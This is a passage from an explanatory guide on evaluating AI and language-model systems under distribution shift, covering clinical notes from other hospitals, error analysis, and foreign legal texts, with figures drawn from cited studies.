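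The models have to differ enough. When the researchers fine-tuned a single base model several times, changing only the order or selection of the training examples, the copies agreed too often on the new data. Starting each copy with different random weights in its last layer worked much better. On questions about Reddit posts, this gave an error of 3.5%, compared with 9.6% for reordered examples and 13.9% for different selections.

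The method also fails when accuracy doesn't follow a line, as with tissue slides from a new hospital. Agreement didn't follow a line there either, which gives the evaluator some warning. The researchers left sets with a weak fit out of their main comparison. The predictions were also unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, so the method is unsuitable for many current systems that consist of a commercial model and a prompt.

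Agreement between models also can't reveal a change in what the labels mean. If ten models all read Millbrook's medicine lists as Northfield's staff would, they will agree on the wrong answers.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that this was more common among accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recurred across different companies' models more often than chance would explain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Testers therefore still need labels for a new source, even when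 models' answers show high agreement.

### Reading the errors

None of these calculations can replace reading a sample of the errors. Researchers who do this often find that many of the errors aren't the model's. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), a study of social factors such as housing and employment, 23 of 78 apparent errors came from the answer key or the scoring. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that about 7.5% of the routine reference values didn't match a manual review. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* sorted the failures on 300 charts. The largest category was disagreement between the human reviewers (28 charts), followed by extraction errors (22), and few errors came from faulty logic.

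Four categories cover most of what an evaluator needs to know about a gap. Suppose that the system made 24 errors on 400 Northfield summaries and 64 on 400 from Millbrook, and that two pharmacists sorted them all:

| Cause | Northfield | Millbrook | Contribution to the gap (points) | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label disagreement: the official answer is wrong or experts differ | 6 | 14 | 2.0 | Revise the guide and relabel both sets |
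| Unfamiliar wording: the answer is there in terms the system doesn't recognize | 4 | 12 | 2.0 | Add local terms and examples |
| Missing information: the system answers "no" when the summary does not say | 2 | 24 | 5.5 | Change the instructions and look elsewhere in the record |
| Wrong reasoning: the text is clear and familiar, but the conclusion is wrong | 12 | 14 | 0.5 | Improve the prompt or the model |
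| Total | 24 | 64 | 10.0 | |

Sorting errors from both hospitals is important because Millbrook's errors alone don't show what causes the gap. Wrong reasoning and label disagreement each account for 14 errors there, but wrong reasoning contributes little to the gap because it is almost as common at Northfield. A better model might still be worthwhile, since it could reduce errors at both hospitals.

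Evaluators should define the categories before reading the errors, or they may fit the errors to a favorite theory. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* did this with four similar categories: a wrong prediction despite clear text, ambiguous text, a wrong label in the cancer registry, and missing text. Even then, an ambiguous sentence can look like a reasoning error to one reader and a label problem to another, so two people should sort the errors independently. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) suggests comparing the model's errors with those of human annotators. If both make the same kind of error, part of the model's error probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

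Language models can help with the sorting, but they aren't reliable enough to do it alone. *MedError* sorted 1,187 errors by older clinical language systems, drawn from three record systems, into 25 classes. It then tested how well six language models could assign those classes. GPT-4o did best, but the researchers found the task inherently difficult because it requires medical knowledge and attention to context. Newer models may do better, and a person can check a sample of their work.

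The pharmacists should also read some of the answers that were marked correct, because a wrong label can make a wrong answer count as correct. If they check only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can only raise the system's score. And if they check those answers more thoroughly at Millbrook than at Northfield, the gap will shrink even though the system hasn't improved.

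## Tests on other hospitals and other reporting styles

Hospitals differ both in their patients and in how staff write about them, and most clinical tests change both at once. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a detector at the Melbourne hospital that supplied its development data and at a regional hospital 150 kilometers away. They also retrained it on the regional hospital's notes, so readers can estimate both the source drop and the target drop.

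### A self-harm detector at two hospitals

When a patient arrives at an Australian emergency department, a nurse writes a short triage note about the problem. The detector uses the note to estimate the probability that the patient has just harmed themselves. It supports a monitoring system that researchers want to use to track how common self-harm is in the state of Victoria. Diagnosis codes are a poor alternative because they capture fewer than 40% of cases in Australian and Canadian emergency departments.

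The detector uses a set of decision trees rather than a large language model. It corrects spelling and expands abbreviations, then counts words and phrases of up to three words. The trees turn the counts of 1,931 selected words and phrases into a probability.

Rozova and colleagues developed the detector on 319,288 notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, written between 2012 and 2017. They tested it on other Melbourne notes from the same years, on Melbourne notes from the next four years, and on ten years of notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital. Trained annotators labeled the notes from both hospitals by the same definitions, without seeing the patients' other data. In earlier work on the Melbourne notes, the annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91). The researchers used the development data to set the threshold for flagging a note at 0.32 and kept it for every test.

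| | Melbourne, 2012–2017 | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Latrobe, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes tested | 79,823 | 329,655 | 316,877 |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The detector continued to perform well over time, but its AUPRC fell by 0.06 when it moved from Melbourne to Latrobe. AUROC did not show this drop because self-harm is rare, at 1.4% of Melbourne patients and 1.7% of Latrobe patients. The reported figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3 in every 1,000 other patients in Melbourne and about 5 in every 1,000 at Latrobe. This increase hardly affects AUROC, but it noticeably lowers precision because there are so few true cases. The difference in prevalence can't explain the fall, since a slightly higher rate of self-harm should have raised precision at Latrobe to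 about 0.82.

A detector retrained only on Latrobe's notes from 2012 to 2017 reached an AUPRC of 0.85. The target drop is therefore about 0.07, compared with a source drop of 0.06, so Latrobe's notes were no harder than Melbourne's for a detector developed on them. The target drop is approximate because the 0.85 comes from cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the notes and testing on the rest) on six years of notes, while the 0.78 covers all ten years. Cross-validation also slightly favors the local detector, because it trains on notes written in the same weeks as its test notes.

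The Latrobe detector matched the Melbourne one only after training on all six years of notes, which Rozova and colleagues estimate take 6,320 person-hours to label. (Their stated rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes gives that figure for all ten years of Latrobe's notes, and about 3,800 hours for six years.) Training on both hospitals' notes together gave an AUPRC of 0.81 in cross-validation, lower than training on either hospital's notes alone, possibly because the same words are stronger evidence of self-harm at one hospital than at the other.

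### What was different about the regional notes

The patients at the two hospitals were similar in age and sex, but Latrobe's notes were longer, averaging 277 characters compared with 130 in Melbourne. They also contained more words about drugs and alcohol, such as "panadol" (a brand of paracetamol), "etoh" (alcohol) and "mg". Rozova and colleagues infer from this vocabulary that self-harm at Latrobe was more often an overdose than an injury, but they did not count the methods that patients used.

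The cleaning of misspellings and abbreviations carried over to Latrobe, even though the detector's dictionary of 43,909 misspellings came entirely from Melbourne. Cleaning raised the share of distinct words that matched the vocabulary of the development notes from less than half to about three-quarters, both in Melbourne's later notes and at Latrobe. It also improved detection, since a detector developed on uncleaned Melbourne notes had an AUPRC of 0.81 instead of 0.85.

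Some errors got through anyway. One note contained "polupharmacy" and "agtiated", which the dictionary didn't recognize, and the detector gave it a 0.1% probability of self-harm, though it was a true case. Another note, after cleaning, read "taken aloe pain killers", where the nurse had presumably written "alot". The detector also flagged a patient with old cuts although the note said there were no new ones. A large language model would probably read all three notes correctly, so these errors are weak evidence of how such a model would do at Latrobe. Differences in patients and in what nurses choose to record would affect a large language model too.

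### When one score hides ten years of changes

Latrobe's overall precision and sensitivity, 0.71 and 0.73, are almost equal. This matters for monitoring because missed cases and false alarms then nearly cancel out in the total. The ratio of flagged notes to true cases is sensitivity divided by precision, or 1.03, so the detector would have overcounted self-harm by only about 3% over ten years.

False positives and missed cases balanced much less well within individual quarters. Precision was low from early 2017 to early 2019, which would have inflated the count. Sensitivity was mostly low until mid-2015 and fell again from the second half of 2020, which would have reduced it. A health department watching these counts could have seen a rise or fall in self-harm that was partly due to changes in the notes.

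Record software may be one reason. Latrobe introduced a new system around April 2019, and the vocabulary of its notes suddenly became more like Melbourne's. Precision recovered at about the same time. But the researchers didn't test whether the software was responsible, and a year later the pandemic changed the notes again, making them less detailed at both hospitals. An evaluator who knows when a hospital changed its software can at least score the records before and after that date separately.

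Melbourne's results were steadier, with small dips in precision in mid-2019 and in sensitivity in early 2020. The team's earlier study included only 2018, and a test on that year alone would have missed both dips.

### How large a fall is usual

The most systematic evidence comes from models that use tables of measurements. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies published up to December 2023 on models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 tested their model at a hospital that had supplied no development data. AUROC was 0.037 lower there on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052).

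Results varied widely around the average. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391 and the largest rise was 0.140. Rockenschaub and colleagues interpret the large rises as a sign that the two groups of patients weren't comparable. They recommend also reporting the score of a model trained only on the external data, which is the reference needed to calculate a target drop.

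The true average for published models may be worse, because researchers who plan an external test may design their models to generalize, and the review could not measure the other 488 studies. The review also excluded models that read free text, so 0.037 is a reference point for language models rather than an estimate of how much performance they lose.

A small fall in AUROC doesn't guarantee that a model is still useful. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The models' AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the organizers also scored their usefulness, based on whether they predicted sepsis between 12 hours before its onset and 3 hours after. By that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, whereas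 its usefulness also depends on when and how often it raises an alarm.

Early tests on clinical text found much larger falls. In *CLIFT*, Pal (2023) fine-tuned 12 small BERT-type models to answer questions about medical records, then tested them on 7,500 new questions about heart disease, cancer, medication, obesity and smoking. F1 fell by 44 to 73 points, and the best model scored only 20 on the obesity questions. These models are now of historical interest. Pal didn't train any model on the new questions, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from poor generalization and how much from harder questions.

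This literature relies too heavily on one hospital for external data. Of the 84 intensive-care studies with an external test, 67 used some version of MIMIC, a public database from a single Boston hospital. Pal's new questions also came from MIMIC, as did Landi and colleagues' test of GatorTron. Good results on the Boston data are useful evidence about a model, but the field knows much less about how models perform at other hospitals.

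### A fall that came from three rare conditions

Fang, Nakashima and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI*, fine-tuned a much larger language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, on 1,778 heart scan reports from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus in Ohio. The model lists the heart conditions mentioned in a report's closing summary, with details such as their severity. The researchers then tested it on 397 other reports from the main campus and 428 from the clinic's Florida campus.

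The two campuses belong to the same hospital system but write reports differently. In Cleveland, a junior specialist drafts each report and a senior physician revises it. In Florida, senior physicians dictate the reports themselves, and their summaries are about a third shorter. The average F1 for detecting a condition was 0.85 in Cleveland, across 31 conditions, and 0.78 in Florida, where two of those conditions never occurred.

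Most of this fall came from three conditions:

| Condition | F1 in Cleveland | F1 in Florida | Florida reports with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrosis of the left ventricle | 0.72 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Heart attack | 0.50 | 0.17 | 8 |
| Thickened papillary muscle | 0.77 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Average of the other 26 conditions | 0.88 | 0.87 | |

The average gives every condition the same weight, so 11 positive labels had a large effect on it. With only two true cases of fibrosis, an F1 of 0.06 means that the model reported fibrosis in about 30 or more summaries where the annotator did not. Some of these mismatches may be disagreements about labels, since the four annotators in Cleveland agreed poorly on fibrosis (kappa of 0.29) and a fifth person labeled all the Florida reports alone.

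For most conditions, the model performed well on shorter reports by different authors. The author's profession also made little difference in Cleveland, where F1 was 0.88 on radiologists' reports and 0.89 on cardiologists'. But Florida is a mild test of how the model performs at a new hospital, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge by calling for tests in other health systems. They also didn't train a local model, so the target drop is unknown.

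### A higher score abroad can hide a loss

The hospitals farthest apart in these studies were in Boston and Hangzhou, China. In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that questions a patient and then lists the most likely diseases. They added two small neural networks, trained on hospital records, to Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, without fine-tuning the language model itself. One network chooses the next question, and the other estimates each disease's probability.

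In the tests, the agent asked ten questions of a second language model, which played the patient and answered from a real medical record. The researchers trained one version of the agent on intensive-care records from MIMIC and another on records of seriously ill patients in Hangzhou. They then tested each version on 2,500 patients from the other hospital, after translating the patients' medical histories.

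| Tested on | Diagnosis counted as found | Qwen 2.5 alone | Agent trained in Boston | Agent trained in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | First guess | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Boston | Among the first five | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Hangzhou, seriously ill patients | First guess | 0.37 | 0.38 | – |
| Hangzhou, seriously ill patients | Among the first five | 0.56 | 0.63 | – |

The Boston agent's first guess was right more often in Hangzhou (0.38) than in Boston (0.31), so its source drop is negative. The untuned model improved even more, so the negative drop is not evidence that training generalized well. Training added 0.08 to the accuracy of the first guess in Boston but only 0.01 in Hangzhou, which is within the margin of error for 2,500 patients. More of the benefit remained in the longer list, where the agent was still 0.07 ahead of the untuned model in Hangzhou.

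In the opposite direction, the agent trained in Hangzhou did worse in Boston than the untuned model. It scored lower than the agent trained in Boston, by 0.13 on the first guess and 0.18 on the first five. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method generalizes well, but their results support this only for the first five guesses of the agent trained in Boston and tested in Hangzhou.

The study can't show which difference was responsible. The records were in different languages, the translation may have introduced errors, and almost half of the Boston admissions involved diseases of the circulation or digestion. The Boston records were also longer, averaging 1,048 words compared with 248 for the Hangzhou hospital as a whole. The study has no local score for the seriously ill patients in Hangzhou, so the Boston agent's target drop for them is unknown.

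### When untuned models lose more

An untuned model was a helpful reference in Boston and Hangzhou, but it isn't always one. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MacBERT, a small Chinese language model, to sort patients' online messages to hospitals into eight types, such as requests for a repeat prescription or questions about test results. The labeled data were 4,814 messages to one hospital in Guangdong. The external source was 497 messages from Haodf, a website that serves patients across China.

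| Model | Weighted F1 at the hospital | Weighted F1 on Haodf | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT, fine-tuned | 0.680 | 0.582 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.196 |
| HuatuoGPT-II, untuned | 0.595 | 0.390 | 0.205 |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different external figures for MacBERT, 0.578, and very different ones for HuatuoGPT-II, 0.190. The table above follows the detailed results, whose confidence intervals match them.)

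The two untuned models each scored 20 points lower on the Haodf messages, which suggests that these messages were harder to classify. Xu and colleagues conclude instead that untuned language models are brittle when the data change, but these two had learned nothing from the hospital's labels, so they could not have been fitted to its data. One difference was the mix of messages. Haodf attracts more people seeking a first consultation, while a fifth of the hospital's messages were requests for repeat prescriptions, which MacBERT recognized very reliably.

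The untuned models' fall probably overstates the extra difficulty. If it were an exact measure, MacBERT's target drop would be about −0.10, meaning it beat a model developed on Haodf by ten points, which is implausible. A better explanation is that fine-tuning taught MacBERT the boundaries between the eight types, such as the one between a follow-up visit and rehabilitation advice, and that this knowledge carried over because the annotators used the same definitions for both sources. The untuned models had to guess where those boundaries were. They weren't guessing at random, though, as Xu and colleagues suggest. A random choice among eight equally common types would be right about one time in eight.

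The study therefore supports fine-tuning for this task, even for use on a second platform. It doesn't show that small models generalize better than large ones, because the large ones were tested without fine-tuning or examples.

### When the total barely changes

*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing no drop in performance. It tested recent general-purpose and medical models without tuning them. Each model played a doctor in a consultation with a simulated patient based on real records, and could take up to 15 turns before it had to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. GPT-5 then graded each consultation on eight aspects of care, deducting points for specified faults such as repeating a question or recommending an unsafe drug.

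The main group consisted of 437 patients from MIMIC. Niu and colleagues added two external groups at increasing distance from it. The first was 119 patients from PMC-Patients, a collection of case reports that resembled the main group in structure. The second was 67 patients from inpatient records of psychological counseling, a very different kind of medicine. GPT-5.5 had the best total on all three, with 3.76, 3.71 and 3.75 out of 5. These are the averages for the 11 models that took all three tests:

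| Aspect of care | MIMIC | Case reports | Psychological records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the patient's history | 2.68 | 2.66 | 2.13 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.66 | 4.63 | 3.96 |
| Diagnosis | 2.96 | 2.84 | 2.76 |
| Safe and justified medication | 3.55 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Weighted total of all eight aspects | 3.54 | 3.50 | 3.57 |

The total was slightly higher on the psychological records than on the main group, even though the models missed more of the patients' histories and lost points for conduct. For GPT-5.5, the score for covering the history fell from 2.48 to 1.44. Scores for medication rose, and because medication has twice the weight of history-taking in the total, the gain offset the losses. A clinic that looked only at the total would not know to check for missing history.

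These results fit the view that general-purpose models without local tuning lose less performance on records from a new source, but they don't establish it, because there is no reference for how hard each of the three sets of records was. The external groups were also small, and language models played the patients and did the grading, which may have hidden some of the peculiarities of real records. Some models may also have seen the case reports in training.

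### Language or reporting practice

When records come from several countries, it is natural to blame language for a drop. Lanz, Datseris and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, conclude that differences in reporting practice matter more. They used 1,596 discharge summaries of stroke patients in Bulgarian, Greek, English, Polish, Romanian and Spanish. The task was to fill in a registry form with up to 238 questions per patient, about treatment times, test results and so on. (There were only 27 Spanish summaries, so they served as a small extra test.)

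The system works in two stages. A small model first finds the words in the summary that answer a question, and a larger model turns those words into an answer for the form. The researchers trained the models for each stage on summaries in the language being tested, on summaries in the other languages, or on both. The table gives averages over five languages for the best model at each stage.

| Training summaries | Finding the evidence (F1) | Answering from the correct evidence (accuracy) |
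|---|---|---|
| Same language | 84.8 | 95.1 |
| Same language and others | 80.7 | 94.8 |
| Other languages only | 63.1 | 89.4 |

Comparing the first and last rows gives a target drop of 21.7 points for finding evidence and 5.6 points for answering. The first figure understates the problem, because the summary contains no evidence for 64% of the questions, and a system gets full marks on these if it returns nothing. A system that always returned nothing would therefore score about 63, roughly what the imported models scored. The pattern also holds within languages. Greek summaries have the fewest questions without evidence (52%), and the imported model scored 55 on them.

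Lanz and colleagues use machine translation to support their conclusion. Adding other countries' summaries to the training data made the first stage worse, even when those summaries were translated into the language being tested. Translating a country's own summaries into other languages did comparatively little harm. This suggests that the summaries' content and how doctors arrange it matter more than the language. But machine translation is an artificial change, and the hospitals, doctors and annotators also differed between languages. A better test would compare summaries from two countries that share a language.

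The more direct evidence is a list of differences that a reader can find in the summaries:

- Bulgarian summaries give cholesterol in millimoles per liter, while most others use milligrams per deciliter.
- Bulgarian doctors use the Glasgow–Liège Coma Scale, an extended version of the Glasgow Coma Scale found elsewhere.
- English summaries give the patient's date of birth but not their age, so the system has to work it out from the date of admission.
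- Polish dates start with the year, Romanian dates often have a two-digit year, and Polish and Bulgarian doctors also write phrases such as "the day before".

The scores fit this list. Results were consistently good for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in every language, but varied considerably for dates, numbers and free text.

The cholesterol example also shows how a reporting difference can make labels wrong. The official form specifies millimoles, but only 46% of the Polish annotators converted the values, and no annotators working in languages other than Bulgarian and Polish did. A value of 200 milligrams per deciliter is about 5.2 millimoles per liter, so a system that converted it correctly would lose points wherever the annotators had not.

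### What a form says when the report is silent

Lanz and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without tuning. It read the whole summary and filled in the form directly. It was right on 79.0% of the questions, compared with 88.5% for the two-stage system trained on each language. Nearly all of this difference came from questions the summary didn't answer.

| Questions | gpt-oss-120B, untuned | System trained on the same language |
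|---|---|---|
| With evidence in the summary | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| Without evidence in the summary | 81.1 | 94.9 |

If a summary doesn't mention a treatment, the annotator still enters something, often a default such as "no", and the choice of default is a local habit. The trained system had learned these habits, but the untuned model had no information about them. On questions with evidence in the summary, the untuned model did almost as well as the trained system on average and better in Polish (71.9, compared with 64.1). The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, since the untuned model is far larger than the two trained ones, but it suggests that local examples are most useful for questions the summary doesn't answer. A hospital that puts its defaults in the prompt might get much of the same benefit without training a model.

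Templates have the same kind of effect because the meaning of a blank depends on the template. In the Northfield example, the medicine lists left out unchanged prescriptions. An evaluator should therefore score questions with and without evidence separately. If scores fall only on the questions without evidence, that points to a difference in local defaults, which clearer instructions may fix.

### Does note length matter?

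The difference in text length between two hospitals doesn't predict the direction or size of a change in performance, though it is the easiest difference to measure. The self-harm detector lost performance when notes became twice as long, and the heart scan model did slightly worse when summaries became a third shorter. When trained and tested in the same language, the best evidence-finding model scored 81.7 on the Polish stroke summaries, which were by far the longest, and 80.7 on the English ones, which were the shortest. It scored about 90 on the Bulgarian and Greek summaries. Lanz and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and errors.

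Length probably matters because of what the extra text contains. At Latrobe, the longer notes mentioned more drugs, including in patients who hadn't harmed themselves, which could mislead a detector that counts words. Longer notes can also help by stating something that a shorter one leaves the reader to guess. Extra text alone hardly changed the second-stage model's accuracy when the stroke researchers gave it passages up to 25 times as long as the evidence itself.

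An evaluator can check the effect of length by comparing error rates on short and long notes, as in the earlier worked example, and reading some of the notes where errors rise. Machine-shortened copies could isolate length better, but they wouldn't reflect how a nurse at a busy hospital leaves out what she thinks the next doctor won't need.

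## Tests on foreign legal and regulatory texts

Unlike medical conditions, laws differ between countries. For example, a contract with a teenager may be binding in one country but not in another. A language model with good reading comprehension can therefore still do badly on foreign legal questions because it lacks knowledge of the foreign law.

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract may need the approval of a parent or other legal representative, and in China its validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. This is a conditional shift because the facts stay the same but the right answer changes with the jurisdiction.

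A change of jurisdiction can also make a test question invalid. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), testers judged Cantonese answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would assist misuse, involved the works of T.S. Eliot. The testers considered it invalid for Canada because Eliot's copyright expired there at the start of 2016. The prompt would still be valid in Britain, where copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death.

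The law that applies to a question can depend on the date as well as the place. *From Query to Counsel* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a parent in China who drove drunk in early 2011 and asked whether this would affect a child's application to an aviation school. Drunk driving became a crime there on 1 May 2011, so an answer based on current law would be wrong.

### Telling missing law from poor reading

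Suppose that developers build a system on Californian contract law and it answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly there. An evaluator then tests it on German questions, and on 40% of them the two laws give opposite answers. If the system still applies Californian law, and does so as well as before, its score in Germany is

$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.58$$

The source drop is 32 points, although the system understands the facts as well as it did at home. To see how much of the drop comes from missing law, the evaluator can repeat the test with more information in the prompt. The results might look like this:

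| What the system receives | Score in Germany (%) | What the improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The facts and the question | 58 | – |
| The same, plus a statement that German law applies | 70 | 12 points came from applying the wrong country's law |
| The same, plus the relevant German provisions | 86 | 16 points came from not knowing what German law says |

The remaining 4 points could come from difficulty applying the German provisions, or the German questions could be harder. Supplying the governing text would recover the first 28 points, while more training on Californian cases would recover little of them.

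A lawyer picks the provisions in this test, but a search program usually has to find them in deployment, so the evaluator should also run the test with the search program's results. Supplying a statute helps less when the answer depends on how courts have interpreted a vague word such as "reasonable".

### The same facts under three laws

CrossLex, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests models on how the law of China, California and Germany applies to identical facts. It has 6,149 questions based on 385 sets of facts, in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law. Some questions name one jurisdiction and ask for the outcome there. Others ask for the correct combination of outcomes in all three, or ask the model to match each jurisdiction to its outcome from a list.

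| Model | China (%) | California (%) | Germany (%) | Combination (%) | All three matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 86.6 | 30.4 |
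| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 89.2 | 12.1 |

The lower rows show how missing legal knowledge can affect scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-8B, both from Chinese developers, did best on Chinese law and much worse on German law. Llama, from an American developer, scored about the same on all three sets of questions, so the German ones probably weren't much harder in themselves.

The near-perfect top scores are less informative because the selection process removed questions that strong models find difficult or disagree about. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer and the supporting law. Legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining questions.

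Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching scores that models often find plausible outcomes but assign them to the wrong jurisdiction. Qwen3.7-Max's results are consistent with this. It matched all three outcomes on 71.8% of questions but scored 80%, 90% and 94% on the individual jurisdictions, so when it didn't match all three, it usually got one or two right.

GPT-5.6, by contrast, usually got all three jurisdictions wrong when it failed. It scored 47% to 51% on the individual jurisdictions and 43.7% on all three together. If it had only swapped two jurisdictions, it would still have matched the third. It is also odd that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed most of these questions, because their predecessors had to agree on the answers before the questions entered the benchmark. A problem with the instructions or the answer format seems at least as likely as confusion about the law.

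The models were also much better at choosing an answer than at citing the law behind it. GPT-5.6 answered 99.6% of the single-jurisdiction questions correctly, but scored only 59.8% when Yang and colleagues multiplied each correct answer by the F1 score of its citations. A search program that supplied legal texts improved the choice of answers in some settings but raised this combined score only a little. The program may have found the wrong provisions, so this result doesn't show that supplying the governing text fails. Fine-tuning small models on the benchmark's training questions improved their citations substantially.

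### German traffic law in Austria and Ireland

CrossLex holds the facts constant, but most tests of foreign law change several things at once. In *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, Siddig and Georges (2026) trained nine small BERT-type models on Germany's road traffic regulations. The models learned to recognize consecutive sentences, group related paragraphs and judge whether an answer to a question was correct. The researchers then tested them, without further training, on questions from Austrian and Irish driving exams.

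The test set contained 963 Austrian and 625 Irish multiple-choice questions, excluding any that needed a picture. Each answer option became a separate judgment of right or wrong, which gave 3,852 Austrian judgments and 2,500 Irish ones. The metric was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". On the Austrian questions, the German training raised macro F1 by 0.041 to 0.158. On the Irish questions, most models gained between 0.002 and 0.082, but one built for Hebrew legal texts lost 0.049.

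Siddig and Georges attribute the larger Austrian gains to the greater overlap between Austrian and German rules. That is plausible, since Irish drivers, for example, keep to the left and so normally overtake on the opposite side from German drivers. But Austria also shares Germany's language and Ireland doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of law from that of language. Language alone can affect legal scores. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that models tended to perform better in languages with syntax more similar to English, although they did better in some languages than in English itself.

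Another experiment by Siddig and Georges comes closer to isolating the effect of language. For their main results, they had trained the models on an English machine translation of the German rules. In this experiment, they used the original German for two of the three training tasks and tested the models on the same English questions about German law. One model's score fell from 0.864 to 0.563, another's hardly changed (0.862 to 0.837), and a third's rose from 0.630 to 0.773. Siddig and Georges conclude that differences between languages are a bigger barrier than differences between traffic laws, but these mixed results only weakly support that conclusion.

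The Austrian and Irish figures are also gains over untuned models, not drops from an in-domain score. No model was trained on Austrian or Irish questions, so the target drop (how far an imported system falls short of a local one) is unknown. On the German questions, two of the untuned models scored about 0.34, roughly what a system gets by always giving the same answer. Training may have taught such models both the rules and how to do the task, so some of the gain may have little to do with traffic law.

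### Victorian criminal law and American questions

The same problem affects a test with a much larger gain. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. A good legal reward model should prefer an answer that the supplied documents support, or a refusal if the documents don't contain the answer.

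The legal training data came from a guide to criminal charges in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers paired better and worse answers to 100 questions about the guide, then trained the models on 940 of these pairs, plus versions whose answers were closer in length. They also included 1,600 pairs from a general collection so the models didn't learn only from Victorian law. They then tested the models on yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes and on US bar exam questions, supplying the relevant legal text with each question. The score is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the better answer, so guessing gives 50%.

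| Test of Ministral-8B | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian criminal law (best version) | 59.3 | 84.9 | 25.6 |
| US housing statutes | 54.2 | 70.4 | 16.2 |
| US bar exam | 56.4 | 60.7 | 4.3 |

Before training, Ministral-8B answered "yes" to almost every housing question, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was "yes" and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2% of them, respectively. The model had learned to tell some of the questions apart, but it had also lost its strong bias toward "yes". An evaluator could measure the effect of this bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the untuned model's score for "yes" before comparing the answers.

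The gain was also specific to Ministral. Two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters gained only 2.6 and 2.2 points on the housing questions, and less than a point on the bar exam. Even Ministral's bar exam gain was well within the margin of error.

Here the language stayed the same, but the country, the area of law and the task all changed. Franzone and colleagues suggest that checking an answer against a text carries over more easily than jurisdiction-specific legal reasoning. The larger gain on housing statutes fits this view, but yes-or-no questions are also simpler than bar exam questions. Testing the same models on Victorian housing law would help separate the effect of the country from that of the subject.

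### Separate tests for language, format and jurisdiction

Lu and colleagues tried to vary one difference at a time. Their system, JurisMA, uses several copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to draft, check and revise legal advice. They trained the model on 39,163 consultations from China, then tested the system on three other benchmarks.

| Intended change | Test | What else changed | JurisMA | Comparison |
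|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 50 English questions about legal rules | The law and the style of answer | 70.5 (similarity to the reference answer) | GPT-4o: 57.9 |
| Format | Chinese reading comprehension | The skill required | 46.6 (F1) | Fuzi-mingcha, a Chinese legal model: 97.6 |
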